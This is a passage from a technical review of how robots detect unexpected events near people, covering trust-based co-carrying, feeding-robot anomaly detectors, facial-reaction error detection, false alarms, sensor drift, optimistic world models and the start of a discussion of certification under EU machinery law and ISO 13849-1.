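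The collision check includes a margin for the farthest the drone may stray from its plan, but the risk from the person is only an estimate. To save time, the software treats the highest risk at any single moment as the risk of the whole path. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

For the tests, 16 people each walked three routes, giving 48 recorded walks. The researchers replayed these walks in simulation with a drone that used either the adaptive method or one of the two fixed values, 10 and 0.05:

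| What the person did | Distance kept from the person | Time to reach the drone's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Walked around a coffee spill unknown to the drone | Larger with the adaptive method | Shorter with the adaptive method |
| Visited two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with the adaptive method |

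Surprisingly, the drone with permanently low confidence came closer to people at the coffee spill than the adaptive one did. This may be because a very uncertain model spreads its probability so thinly that few individual places exceed the 1 percent limit. If so, more uncertainty doesn't always produce more caution, and a designer would have to check how the planner handles a very flat forecast.

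The people in the recordings could not react to the simulated drone, which matches the model's assumption that people ignore the robot. The researchers also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration. A drone that moves at 0.25 metres per second can't rely on speed to avoid someone walking at about 1 metre per second when the forecast is wrong, so the early widening is useful.

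### Carrying a load together

A robot can't keep its distance from a person when both are holding the same object. In *Safe Human-Robot Collaborative Transportation via Trust-Driven Role Adaptation* (Zheng, Bujarbaruah and colleagues, 2022), a person and a UR5e arm carry a rigid object past obstacles, and each may know of obstacles that the other doesn't. An unexpected push from the person could therefore mean that they have noticed an obstacle that the robot doesn't know about.

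Twenty times a second, the software plans the total force and torque $u^\star$ that the object needs. It assumes that a cooperative person supplies half of it, and sensors on the robot measure what the person really applied a moment earlier. The difference $\Delta u$ determines a "trust" value,

$$\alpha = 1 - \min\left\{1, \frac{\lVert \Delta u \rVert}{\delta}\right\}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of error at which trust reaches zero. The robot then applies

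$$\alpha\, u_r + (1 - \alpha)\, u_h$$

where $u_r$ is its planned share and $u_h$ the person's measured push. With high trust the robot leads, and with low trust it follows.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\delta$ is 40 newtons and the plan has each partner push forwards with 10 newtons. The person pushes left with 20 newtons. The error is about 22 newtons, so trust is 0.44. The robot pushes with about 4 newtons forwards and 11 to the left, mostly helping the person with the detour. If the push is also more than 30 degrees away from the predicted direction, the software adds imaginary obstacles on the side the person is pushing away from, so that the next plan goes around them too.

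Following the person is dangerous because they may be steering towards something only the robot has detected, so the controller includes a safe stop. It brakes the object if trust is below one half and the object is within 15 centimetres of an obstacle known to the robot and approaching it faster than 5 centimetres per second. In one test without the safe stop, the robot helped a person carry the object into a simulated wall that the person could not see.

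Zheng and colleagues compared their method with a controller that ignores the person's input, over 100 random arrangements of start, goal and obstacles:

| | Ignores the person | Trust and safe stop |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed without a collision | 51 | 88 |
| Average peak force from the person | 63 N | 54 N |
| Average time the person pushed with more than 30 N | 5.9 s | 2.3 s |

This is some of the best evidence for using prediction errors about a person, because the error changed what a real robot did while someone held the other end. But some of the obstacles existed only in software, and Zheng and colleagues don't state how many people took part. The 100 runs also don't show how much of the benefit came from following and how much from the safe stop.

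The collisions in the table are between the object and the obstacles. If a person stumbled and dragged the object down, the trust value would also fall, and the robot would add its own force to the pull when no known obstacle was near. A robot that carries heavy loads with people would need a separate limit on how fast it may follow them.

### Feeding, bathing and scratching an itch

Care robots have to work close to a person's body, so they can't rely on distance for safety. In *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017) equipped a feeding robot with sensors for sound, force on the spoon, joint torque, and the positions of the spoon and mouth. The detector checks 17 signals from these sensors 20 times a second. Its network reconstructs a mean and a variance for each signal, and the anomaly score rises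 as the actual readings become less likely under that reconstruction. Park and colleagues preferred reconstruction to forecasting because outside influences can make a time series impossible to predict.

The threshold depends on the phase of the meal. A second model learns from normal runs which score $\hat{f}(z)$ to expect in each internal state $z$ of the network, and the alarm threshold is

$$\eta = \hat{f}(z) + c$$

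with a constant $c$ for the sensitivity. This is a promising way round the trouble with thresholds based on the clock, because a person who pauses before taking a bite should keep the network in much the same state. It detected more anomalies than a fixed threshold at the same false alarm rate.

The data came from 1,555 feeding runs with 24 able-bodied people. Of these, 1,203 were normal runs used for pretraining. The test used the other 352, from eight people, and each person's runs were tested with a network that had learned from the other seven people's runs. Anomalies were caused deliberately in 160 of the test runs. The 12 kinds included a hand touching the robot, a face that the camera couldn't see, a spoon that hit or missed the mouth, a loud noise and a frozen system. The detector had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for the best alternative on the same signals.

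The test was careful for its time, but the participants acted out the anomalies after watching demonstration videos. They also kept their upper bodies still to imitate limited mobility. Someone with a tremor or sudden spasms moves differently, and a detector for that person would probably need recordings of their normal movements.

Tytarenko (2024), in *Detecting Unsafe Behavior in Neural Network Imitation Policies for Caregiving Robotics*, asked how early such a score could stop a learned policy. The policies imitated recorded demonstrations of four care tasks in simulation, and the comparison covered six detectors. They included the disagreement of five networks that predict the next state, and a normalising flow, which is a network that estimates how likely a run is under the demonstrations. Tytarenko adapted the flow to unfinished runs by hiding the later part of each demonstration during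 training. These are its results after 10, 50 and 100 percent of the maximum run length, with the false alarm rate per successful run at a threshold that catches 95 percent of failures:

| Task | AUC, 10% | AUC, 50% | AUC, 100% | False alarms, 10% | False alarms, 50% | False alarms, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 64% | 21% | 0.1% |
| Moving a person's arm | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 72% | 16% | 3% |
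| Bed bathing | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 87% | 50% | 22% |
| Scratching an itch | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 81% | 65% | 30% |

Early in a run, a threshold strict enough to catch nearly all failures would therefore also stop most successful runs. The near-perfect figures at the end are less impressive than they look because, as Tytarenko points out, failed runs last for the full time limit while most successful ones end after 50 to 75 percent of it, so length alone can separate them. On bed bathing, one disagreement-based detector had an AUC of 0.71 at 75 percent of the maximum length and 1.00 at the end. That rise probably reflects run length more than better detection of failures. The figures at 10 to 50 percent of the maximum length are the relevant ones for stopping a robot.

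### The person's face as an alarm

People who work with a robot also make predictions, and they often react with their faces, voices and eyes when the robot does something they did not expect. According to a review described in *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of reactions to failures by a medical robot, such cues can appear before anyone complains or abandons the task. A monitor that detects these cues needs no model of the task, because the person supplies the prediction.

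Gaze can indicate where the problem is. In *Gaze for Error Detection During Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, Aronson and Admoni recorded 24 people using a joystick to make a robot arm spear a marshmallow. People normally looked at the tip of the fork or at the marshmallow. When the robot's elbow was about to get in the way, they looked at the elbow, and when the arm blocked their view, they moved their heads. Both responses occurred at least five times. Aronson and Admoni propose that the robot respond by rearranging its joints or handing back full control, but they did not build or test a detector.

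Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, built a detector that uses people's facial reactions to identify robot errors. They asked 23 people to teach a robot arm to unpack pasta boxes, and programmed the arm to drop the second box. Software measured 17 facial muscle movements three times a second, and a small neural network classified each moment as a reaction or not. The alarm went off when enough moments within 3.67 seconds were classified as reactions. People's faces changed half a second after the drop on average, but the alarm came after 3.25 seconds. The system detected every drop, with about 0.6 false alarms per trial.

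These figures leave out four people. Two showed no visible reaction, and the detector missed the error both times. The other two reacted to almost everything the robot did and caused two false alarms each. In a second study, five new people watched the robot make other mistakes while sorting pipes. The average delay rose to about 6 seconds, and the detector missed 27 percent of the errors. All the false alarms came from reactions to other things the robot had done, often good ones, because the software could not tell a pleased face from a dismayed one.

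Detecting failed interactions is often harder with unfamiliar people. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) describes an earlier detector for a small humanoid that gave instructions for building a LEGO model. The detector was less effective with people it had not been trained on. It was also less effective when the robot broke a social norm, which some people did not regard as a mistake.

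A robot can ask the person when a facial expression is ambiguous. In Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, the robot pauses when a face or a remark suggests a mistake, provided it has moved within the last three seconds. It then asks a question, such as whether everything is going to plan. If the person says nothing is wrong, the software temporarily raises its detection threshold. Fourteen people worked with this robot, and 14 others with one that responded only when they reported a mistake.

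The robot that also used facial reactions detected mistakes sooner, after 9.0 seconds instead of 11.2 in an assembly task and after 4.8 instead of 6.7 in a packing task. It detected all the mistakes that people noticed, but largely because they reported aloud most of those it had not detected from their reactions. Combining the published shares gives about 23 percent of detections from facial reactions in assembly and 46 percent in packing. Stiber and colleagues give no count of false alarms, although they mention that people responded well to the robot's unnecessary questions.

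Taking several seconds to detect a mistake is acceptable when a robot has put a nut jar in the wrong box, but too slow for stopping a moving arm. People also react only to mistakes they can see, and someone with their back to the robot won't see the gripper coming.

Reactions become harder to interpret outside the laboratory. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 39 visits by 49 people, some in groups of up to seven. People laughed at 35 percent of the robot's errors, but they also laughed at other moments in 33 percent of the visits. Phones, friends and passers-by also caused reactions. To prevent collisions, the researchers relied on a camera rather than people's reactions, and the robot paused when the camera detected a hand in its working area.

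### Which results came from live trials

For safety, the strongest test is one in which the score controls the robot while a person is present. Few of these studies ran one:

| Study | People | Did the score change what the robot did? |
|---|---|---|
| Schirmer and colleagues, bolts | Not stated | No, tested on recordings |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, cups | 6 | No, tested on recordings |
| Fisac and colleagues, walking | 16 | Only in a demonstration; the measured results replay recorded walks |
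| Zheng and colleagues, carrying | Not stated | Yes, with some simulated obstacles |
| Park and colleagues, feeding | 24, of whom 8 in the test | No, tested on recordings |
| Tytarenko, care tasks | None | No, scored simulated runs |
| Stiber and colleagues, faces, 2022 | 23, then 5 | No, though the detector ran live with the 5 |
| Stiber and colleagues, pause and ask, 2025 | 28 | Yes, for 14 of them |
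| Stiber and colleagues, coffee, 2026 | 49 | No, researchers coded the reactions afterwards |

One of the two full closed-loop trials counted collisions between an object and its surroundings, and the other counted wrongly handled pipes and groceries. Neither measured whether an alarm kept the robot from hurting anyone.

Recordings are also limited because people change their behaviour when the robot responds to them. In the packing task of the 2025 trial, people whose robot sometimes paused to ask a question reported mistakes unprompted after 4.0 seconds, compared with 6.7 seconds in the other group. The gap in the assembly task was smaller, 9.8 against 11.2 seconds, and could be due to chance by the usual two-sided test. A threshold set on recordings of people working without a monitor may therefore be wrong once the monitor is on, so some of the normal runs used for calibration should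 come from people who are already used to its interruptions.

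## Why alarms miss dangers and fire on harmless events

Workers who are used to a monitor still do things its model doesn't predict, and most of these surprises put nobody at risk. Some dangers, on the other hand, come as no surprise at all. A workshop can produce every combination:

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | A colleague in a new yellow jacket walks past behind the robot | A hand reaches between the gripper's fingers as they close |
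| Expected | The arm puts a cup on its usual saucer | The arm swings a hot soldering iron past a worker's face, as it did in every recording |

An alarm based on prediction error helps only with the hand in the gripper. The yellow jacket causes a needless stop, which can occasionally do harm. The soldering iron raises no alarm because the model learned that movement from the recordings and predicts it accurately. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, since a threshold low enough to catch the iron would also stop the robot for many harmless events like the jacket.

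### Detecting a change and preventing an accident

Detector tests usually count any alarm after a change as correct, whether or not the change mattered. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) also checks whether the alarms came early enough to prevent an accident. In its tests, a simulated robot arm picks up a box and moves it to a target, and its policy succeeds in 99 of 100 normal runs. The researchers changed one thing at a time and ran the same policy 100 times with each change. They counted a run as dangerous if the box fell more than 10 centimetres onto the floor or the table.

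| Change | Runs completed | Runs with a dangerous drop | Drops that freezing the arm could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 | – |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 |
| Box slides at 0.25 metres per second | 44 | 68 | 27 |

In the 100 runs with the heavy box, the completed runs and dangerous runs add up to 112, so the arm dropped the box and still finished the task in at least 12 of them. A monitor that predicted only task failure would not have stopped those runs unless it raised a false alarm.

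The last column comes from replays in which the researchers froze the arm one step before each drop, then two steps before, and so on until the box no longer fell. On average, the arm had to freeze 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change. Freezing prevented fewer than half of the drops with the sliding box, probably because the box keeps sliding while the arm stands still. Preventing the other 41 drops would have required a different fallback, even with a perfect detector.

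They compared three detectors, all built from 100 normal runs. The nearest-state detector measures how far the current state is from the closest recorded one. A recurrent network (LSTM) predicts several steps ahead without using the actions. PEDM, the five-network detector that Haider and Roscher had helped develop, predicts one step ahead from the state and the action. When every step of a changed run counted as abnormal, the three had nearly equal average AUCs of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90.

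Haider and colleagues then set each threshold so that 99 percent of normal steps stayed below it, and accepted an alarm only if freezing the arm at that moment would still have prevented the drop. In this table, the first figure in each cell is the share of preventable drops with a timely alarm. The second is the false alarm rate, apparently the share of runs without such a drop that still set off the alarm:

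| Change | Nearest state | LSTM | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 83% / 100% | 94% / 98% | 98% / 98% |
| Heavier box | 10% / 40% | 13% / 54% | 43% / 56% |
| Sphere | 58% / 97% | 69% / 97% | 81% / 98% |
| Near the edge | 92% / 86% | 67% / 70% | 75% / 52% |
| Sliding box | 18% / 100% | 32% / 100% | 29% / 100% |
| Average | 52% / 85% | 55% / 84% | 65% / 81% |

With the larger box, all three detectors had an AUC of 0.99 under the usual method, but their false alarm rates were close to 100 percent under the stricter one. The usual method counts an alarm as correct because the box is larger, while the stricter method counts the same alarm as false if the arm handled the box safely.

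The box near the edge was the only case in which any detector responded more often to dangerous runs than to harmless ones. This comparison is slightly unfair because an alarm must come early to count as a detection, while a false alarm can probably come at any time. The threshold also contributes to the false alarms. If each normal step has an independent 1 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, about 40 percent of ordinary 50-step runs would contain an alarm. That could explain the lowest false alarm rate in the table but not the rates near 100 percent.

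### What counts as unknown

The strictest definition treats everything outside the training recordings as unknown. This makes it easy to say how the robot behaves in known situations, but almost nothing in a real workshop would qualify as known. Haider and colleagues therefore list seven ways to define how similar a new situation is to the recorded ones:

| What the definition compares | Something that would count as unknown | Drawback |
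|---|---|---|
| Single states | A box closer to the edge than in any recording | Ignores how things move |
| Sequences of states and actions | An unusual detour | A familiar movement in a new place can seem stranger than a new movement in a familiar place |
| The process behind the data | A command with an unusual effect | A model can only approximate the process |
| Physical settings, such as friction | A stiff joint | Someone has to decide which settings matter |
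| Meaning | A hand where the box should be | No general way to measure it |
| Future reward | A position from which the robot tends to fail | The reward is usually unavailable in operation |
| The task | Throwing boxes instead of picking them up | The surroundings may not have changed at all |

The three detectors correspond to the definitions based on states, sequences and the process, and which one looks best depends on the definition chosen. The nearest-state detector is better for a factory where boxes may be left in odd places. It had the highest AUC near the edge (0.83, compared with 0.77 for PEDM) and raised a timely alarm for 92 percent of the preventable drops. PEDM is better where weights may be mislabelled. The sensor data contain only positions and movements, so the extra weight doesn't affect them until the gripper moves the box. With the heavy box, PEDM raised timely alarms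 for four times as many drops as the nearest-state detector, even though the AUCs were all between 0.76 and 0.78.

None of the three definitions includes harm, though the one based on future reward comes closest to measuring consequences. Haider and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection is too sensitive and not specific enough to tell whether a situation is a threat. They tested one simulated task with a falling box as the only danger, so the exact rates would differ elsewhere.

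### Weighting surprise by its consequences

In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues base the alarm on the planner's cost, a number that rises as a driving situation gets worse. Suppose the software predicts that a neighbouring car will stay in its lane. If the car instead turns into the autonomous vehicle's lane, the cost rises and the alarm goes off. If it turns away, the prediction is still wrong, but the cost falls and there is no alarm.

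The prediction software draws $M$ possible futures for each nearby road user, and the planner computes the cost of each. The monitor sorts these predicted costs from lowest to highest. When the moment arrives, it computes the actual cost $c^\star$ and raises an alarm if

$$c^\star \geq \hat{c}^{(M-n)}$$

so at most $n$ of the predicted costs can be higher than the actual one. The planner needs most of these numbers anyway, and the extra check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

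Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as an actual cost in the top 5 percent of the predicted distribution. With $n = 0$, a false alarm requires all $M$ samples to fall outside that top 5 percent, which has a probability of $0.95^M$. With 59 samples, this is just under 5 percent. But the bounds on false alarms and missed detections always add up to 1, so the bound on missed detections is about 95 percent, which is too high to be useful. Both actual error rates can be low, but the bounds can guarantee this for only one of them at a time.

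The main test used 2,568 short periods of simulated driving, and researchers labelled by hand the 3.5 percent that contained a harmful prediction error. With the best threshold for each method, the cost-based monitor had a false alarm rate of 8.4 percent and missed 7.9 percent of the harmful errors. A baseline that flagged any unlikely movement had a false alarm rate of 45.9 percent and missed 24.5 percent. At these rates, about 28 percent of the cost-based monitor's alarms would be correct, compared with 6 percent of the baseline's. On recordings of human drivers without any collisions, the baseline flagged 58.5 percent of the periods and the cost-based monitor about 6 percent.

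However, someone has to write the planner's cost function in advance. In the main test, it has seven weighted terms, including time to collision, distance to other road users, speed and comfort. The alarm can't respond to a danger that none of the terms measures. For example, if a robot arm's cost function were based on the distance to a person's hand, the cost would not change when the arm picked up a knife. The definition of an anomaly also needs tuning. When Farid and colleagues set the monitor to miss less than 5 percent of anomalies, it missed 13.9 percent of the errors that people had labelled as harmful, because many of them fell outside the top 5 percent. A cut-off near 35 percent would have matched the labels better.

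The cost-based monitor still depends on surprise. If the model correctly predicts that another car will cut in, the actual cost matches the predicted cost and the monitor raises no alarm. This is reasonable in a car whose planner already works to avoid that outcome, but the monitor would not help with the soldering iron if the robot's policy had no such cost.

A supervisor can also provide the missing knowledge by labelling examples. In Vanc, Franzese and colleagues (2025), in *ILeSiA*, a person watches a robot arm with a camera near its gripper and labels moments as safe or risky. An autoencoder compresses each image to 12 numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its training examples, combines these with the time within the task and outputs a predicted risk $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. The risk score is

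$$r = \mu + \sigma$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Above 0.5, the arm pauses and the supervisor confirms or rejects the alarm. The answer becomes a new training example.

Because time is an input, the same image can be safe at one moment and risky at another. In the door-opening task, an open door is a fault at the start but the intended result at the end.

Vanc and colleagues tested three tasks on an electronics board: picking up a peg, opening a door and putting the peg back. On the kinds of fault included in the training data, their method was right in 92 to 99 percent of cases, and an ordinary neural network was nearly as good. On hands and tangled cables, which were new to both, their method was right in 84, 92 and 74 percent of cases in the three tasks, but the neural network in only 40, 28 and 52 percent. Their method did better because its uncertainty term treats an unfamiliar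 image as risky until a person has labelled it.

Under this policy, the labels help only in situations that resemble ones the supervisor has already judged, so a harmless new object will still stop the arm the first time. Marking a distant hand as safe may also make the model less likely to flag a nearby one, if the two images are similar enough after compression. The tests contained only 100 cases of new faults, all under laboratory lighting, so a workshop with changing light would probably need many more labels.

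### Noise that never becomes predictable

If a welding torch flickers at the edge of the robot's camera image, the model can't predict the individual flashes, so the prediction error stays high all day although nothing is wrong. The baseline that flagged most of the harmless driving recordings had a similar problem, because people on the road regularly do unlikely things. Noise can also hide real events. Domberg and Schildbach, for example, could not distinguish some of their changes from noise.

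Dividing each error by its predicted spread reduces false alarms but makes dangers harder to detect where that spread is large. In an invented example, a pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of 2 units on the bench and 40 units near the torch. A hand changes the brightness by 60 units, which is 30 standard deviations on the bench but only 1.5 near the torch, so the monitor would ignore a hand there.

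A better remedy is to remove the noise from the comparison, either by moving the torch out of view or by comparing the positions of objects instead of pixels. If the monitor has several models, the designer can also use Seo and colleagues' safety filter, which subtracts predicted randomness from the models' disagreement. The filter still needs a separate sensor for hands.

### Faults smaller than the normal variation

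Work that involves contact has its own noise, and small faults can disappear in it. Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, trained autoencoders on normal runs of three industrial tasks: plugging in a cable, driving screws and polishing metal. The inputs included forces, speeds and positions, recorded 500 times a second. In the polishing task, the detector caught only severe disturbances reliably:

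| Polishing fault | AUC |
|---|---|
| A person pushes the arm | 0.93 |
| A hard obstacle imitates an unpolished defect | 0.71 |
| The part is displaced by less than 3 centimetres | 0.37 |
| The surface is rougher than usual | 0.27 |
| The sandpaper has the wrong grit | 0.14 |

Grambow and colleagues attribute the poor results to the large variation in polishing forces during normal runs. For the rough surface and the displaced part, the forces had an average range of 28 newtons and a variance of 28 N², the same as in normal runs, so a simple check of force size would also have found nothing unusual.

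The other tasks were mostly easier. The detector had AUCs of at least 0.96 for a blocked screw hole and a misaligned screwdriver, but only 0.52 for a missing screw. Without a screw, the forces covered a smaller range than normal, and a detector that has processed plenty of contact-free movement may reconstruct them easily. A sensor at the screwdriver's tip seems a better way to detect a missing screw than a more elaborate anomaly score.

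Longer windows of readings can help detect other subtle faults. When the researchers moved the connector in the cabling task, the detector reached an AUC of 0.78 with windows of 500 readings, but less than 0.4 with windows of 50 or 100. The longer window covers a full second, so the alarm may come later. Over all the cabling faults, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.78 when the number of normal training runs rose from 10 to 20, possibly because the additional runs were more varied and led the model to classify more faults as normal.

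In live use, a different starting position was enough to cause false alarms. The researchers suggest allowing for the higher variation during contact, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each stage. This would help during free movement, but the polishing faults occur during contact, where the threshold would still have to be high.

### Unfamiliar readings with perfect scores

An AUC of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen moment with the wrong sandpaper had a lower anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal moment 86 percent of the time. The large variation in polishing forces doesn't fully explain this, because noise that only hid the fault would give an AUC of about 0.5. Either the wrong sandpaper produced signals that were easier to reconstruct, or the moments labelled as faulty came from parts of the run that were easier to reconstruct anyway.

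Reconstruction error is low whenever the network can copy its input, and training on normal data doesn't teach it to copy faults badly. An autoencoder that has learned to compress images of a cluttered workshop may also reproduce a plain grey image accurately, even though the grey image means something is covering the camera.

Likelihood has a similar weakness, which a calculation can show. Take 100 independent sensor channels whose normal readings follow bell curves. Divide each deviation from the average by its standard deviation, square it and add up the results:

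$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{100}\left(\frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

The likelihood is highest when $D$ is zero, but $D$ is rarely near zero in normal operation because each channel adds about 1 on average. In 98 percent of normal moments, $D$ lies between 70 and 136. If a software fault replaces every reading with its long-term average, $D$ drops to zero and the frozen data has the highest possible likelihood under the model. A monitor that raises an alarm only when $D$ exceeds 136 will miss this fault.

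The remedy is to add a lower threshold, so that a score below 70 also raises an alarm. The drift-corrected score from Mittag and colleagues already works this way, because it takes the absolute difference from the normal score. Checking both ends might have caught the wrong sandpaper too, but it causes more false alarms unless the designer raises the upper threshold.

Poor reconstruction can also cause false alarms. In one test by Vanc and colleagues, the autoencoder left the peg out of its reconstruction although the peg was in place, and the system raised an alarm. They recommend retraining the autoencoder with new images after each run. In a shared workspace, a person should check those images first, or the autoencoder will also learn to reconstruct any faults they show.

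### Slow drift

Slow drift hardly affects one-step prediction errors, but it can become dangerous. Suppose a force sensor's readings drift downward by 0.01 newtons every second, and the model makes ten predictions a second. The drift makes each prediction wrong by only 0.001 newtons. After ten minutes, the sensor reads 6 newtons too low, and a gripper that uses those readings to limit its force squeezes 6 newtons too hard.

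Danesh and Fern found that longer forecasts help with faster drift, but here a 20-step forecast would still be wrong by only 0.02 newtons. A cumulative sum would need a slack term smaller than 0.001 newtons, and ordinary noise would probably overwhelm it.

Sensor drift is much easier to detect with a fixed reference. The force sensor should read zero whenever the gripper is open and empty, so a reading of $-6$ newtons reveals the fault at once. To check a joint angle sensor, the robot can touch its arm to a mechanical stop at the start of each shift and compare the reading with the stop's known angle. These checks don't need a learned model, and they work even if the monitor's threshold has drifted along with the sensor.

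### When the monitor and the policy share a blind spot

Many monitors save computation by taking their input from the policy's own image encoder. If the encoder turns two images $x$ and $x'$ into the same features, $\phi(x) = \phi(x')$, any score based on those features is the same for both. A policy whose encoder can't distinguish a glove on the bench from a gloved hand may therefore reach for the hand, and a monitor using the same features can't flag the mistake.

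An encoder can lose details that matter for safety, as happened in the peg-picking task. The grasp fails if the peg is rotated by more than about 30 degrees, but an autoencoder with only 12 numbers per image often blurred the rotation. With 48 or 64 numbers, it preserved more of the angles. But with more than 16 numbers, the Gaussian process gave high uncertainty for almost every image, including those close to the training data. Vanc and colleagues therefore had to trade image detail against the ability to recognise familiar scenes.

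The earlier layers of ResNet-50, a network trained on ordinary photographs, were better for detecting a cable caught in the gripper, and its later layers were better for telling an open door from a closed one. The choice of layer can therefore determine which faults a monitor can detect, before anyone chooses a score or threshold.

A related problem arises when the policy and the monitor are trained on the same data. If every recording shows workers reaching over the moving arm, both will treat this as normal. The advantage that Domberg and Schildbach see in shared data applies only to situations missing from the data, so it does not help with dangers that the data include but nobody has labelled.

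The most reliable remedy is a second monitor with different inputs. A joint-torque monitor can detect contact with the gloved hand even if every camera-based system has mistaken the hand for a glove, but only after the arm has touched it. To avoid contact, the robot needs a separate sensor for people, such as a scanner that measures distance without having to recognise objects.

### World models that predict success

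A model trained mostly on successful runs can also systematically predict success when the robot will fail. In *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark of robot world models, the model Wan2.2 received an instruction describing a robot that fails to lift a milk carton, as the real robot had. The generated video showed the robot grasping and lifting the carton cleanly, with no visible flaw. *MiraBench* attributes this to a learned expectation of success.

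Two studies from October 2026 measured the problem in more detail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took successful demonstrations from the robot simulator LIBERO and changed the actions partway through, for instance by releasing an object too early or gripping it too weakly. They then ran the altered actions to see which failed. The world model Cosmos Policy predicts a value that should be higher for actions that lead to success. Even after extra training on the simulator's official data, it predicted a value above 0.5 for 80 percent of 484 held-out failures.

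The model's main weakness was that it hardly distinguished failures from successes. Its average value was 0.602 for failing actions and 0.605 for successful ones, and the AUC was 0.495. Xu and colleagues explain that this can happen when the training data contain only one action for each situation. A model can then fit the outcomes perfectly by learning which situations usually end well and ignoring the action.

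Their remedy, CureWM, also trains the model on altered runs. Each one begins exactly like a successful demonstration and then diverges, so the same situation appears with different actions and outcomes. After this training, the share of failures with a high predicted value fell to 30–43 percent in four separately trained models. In the best model, the average predicted value was 0.30 for failing actions and 0.58 for successful ones, and the AUC rose to 0.74.

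Ordinary failures by the robot's own policy helped much less than altered demonstrations. In a matched comparison with 140 failures of each kind, the gap between the values for success and failure was 0.014 with the policy's new failures and 0.124 with the altered demonstrations. The shared beginnings may explain the difference, but the two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures.

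This repair is only partial. The best model also wrongly predicted failure for 38 percent of successful runs, up from 31 percent. Only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations that were absent from the official training data. On a group of longer tasks, the AUC stayed at 0.49. The model predicted success for just 2.5 percent of the failures there, but it also predicted failure for 99 percent of the successes, so its low rate of missed failures does not show that it can recognise failure.

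Another world model, Ctrl-World, predicts video and was tested on a real arm moving a cup. For actions that fail, its predictions looked like success in 27 of 30 cases, and training on altered runs reduced this to 10 of 30. The automatic measure used to count these cases seems too harsh. It counted six successes among the repaired model's 15 videos from the first half of the test, while three people who watched them judged that none showed success.

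Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, asked whether world models fail in the same way as the real task or simulator. They let robot policies act inside seven world models and compared the results with runs in the original environment. These are some of their results for a simulated two-armed robot:

| Measurement | Seven world models | Repeating the original simulation |
|---|---|---|
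| Average error in how often a policy makes planning or execution mistakes | 16 to 34 percentage points | 6 percentage points |
| Correlation with the stages at which different policies really fail | $-0.12$ to 0.10 | 0.90 |

Even a world model that ranked policies fairly well could place their failures at the wrong stage of a task. In one task with blocks of different sizes, 66 percent of runs in the actual simulator failed while the robot was grasping the small block. In the world model DreamDojo, only 6 percent failed at that stage, and 46 percent failed while the robot was putting a block down.

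The researchers also looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy much less reliable. The world models underestimated the effect in 400 of 420 comparisons, or 95 percent. Turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

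### Which warning scores this affects

An optimistic world model is most damaging to scores that rely on a predicted outcome. Liu and colleagues' monitor simulates 200 futures and requests help if they look like failures, so it won't request help if the model predicts success for actions that would fail. Seo and colleagues' safety filter has the same weakness. Its uncertainty term provides some protection, but not if all the networks wrongly predict success.

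*Foresight* is a less clear case because its classifier learns from labelled failures. The classifier can compensate for optimistic predictions, but only if they differ at least slightly between successful and failed runs.

An optimistic model may still produce a prediction error when an action fails, and its optimism can even make the error larger. If the model predicts that the milk carton will rise and the camera shows it still on the plate, the mismatch is obvious. The alarm comes too late to prevent the failed lift, but it can stop the next movement. The mismatch may be brief, because the model's next prediction starts from an image that already shows the carton on the plate. The monitor therefore needs a latch to keep the alarm on after the mismatch disappears.

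World-model errors don't directly affect scores computed without a world model, such as joint-torque residuals, which depend on the physics of the arm, and plan-consistency scores, which compare the policy's own plans. The *WorldFailBench* results also may not fully apply to monitors, because its world models had to replace the real surroundings for a whole task, so small errors could build up. Errors have less time to grow in a monitor that receives a new camera image several times a second.

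Training a world model on failures could weaken prediction error as an alarm. The retrained model might correctly predict that the carton will slip, so the error would stay small when it does. The robot would need to act on the predicted failure instead. Xu and colleagues did not test this trade-off, so a designer who retrains a model this way should recalibrate both scores and perhaps keep a copy of the old model to compute the prediction error.

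## Whether a learned alarm can serve as a certified safety function

Stricter rules apply to a robot's alarm once people depend on it for protection. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Suppose an alarm based on prediction error stops an arm when a hand comes near the gripper. A missed detection doesn't increase the risk if a laser scanner would have stopped the arm anyway. But if the designer left out the scanner because of the alarm, the alarm is a safety function, and someone has to show how rarely it fails.

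### What the designer has to show

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. Each level covers a range of average probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it prevents the safety function from working, for example when a relay contact welds shut and a stop signal can no longer cut the power.

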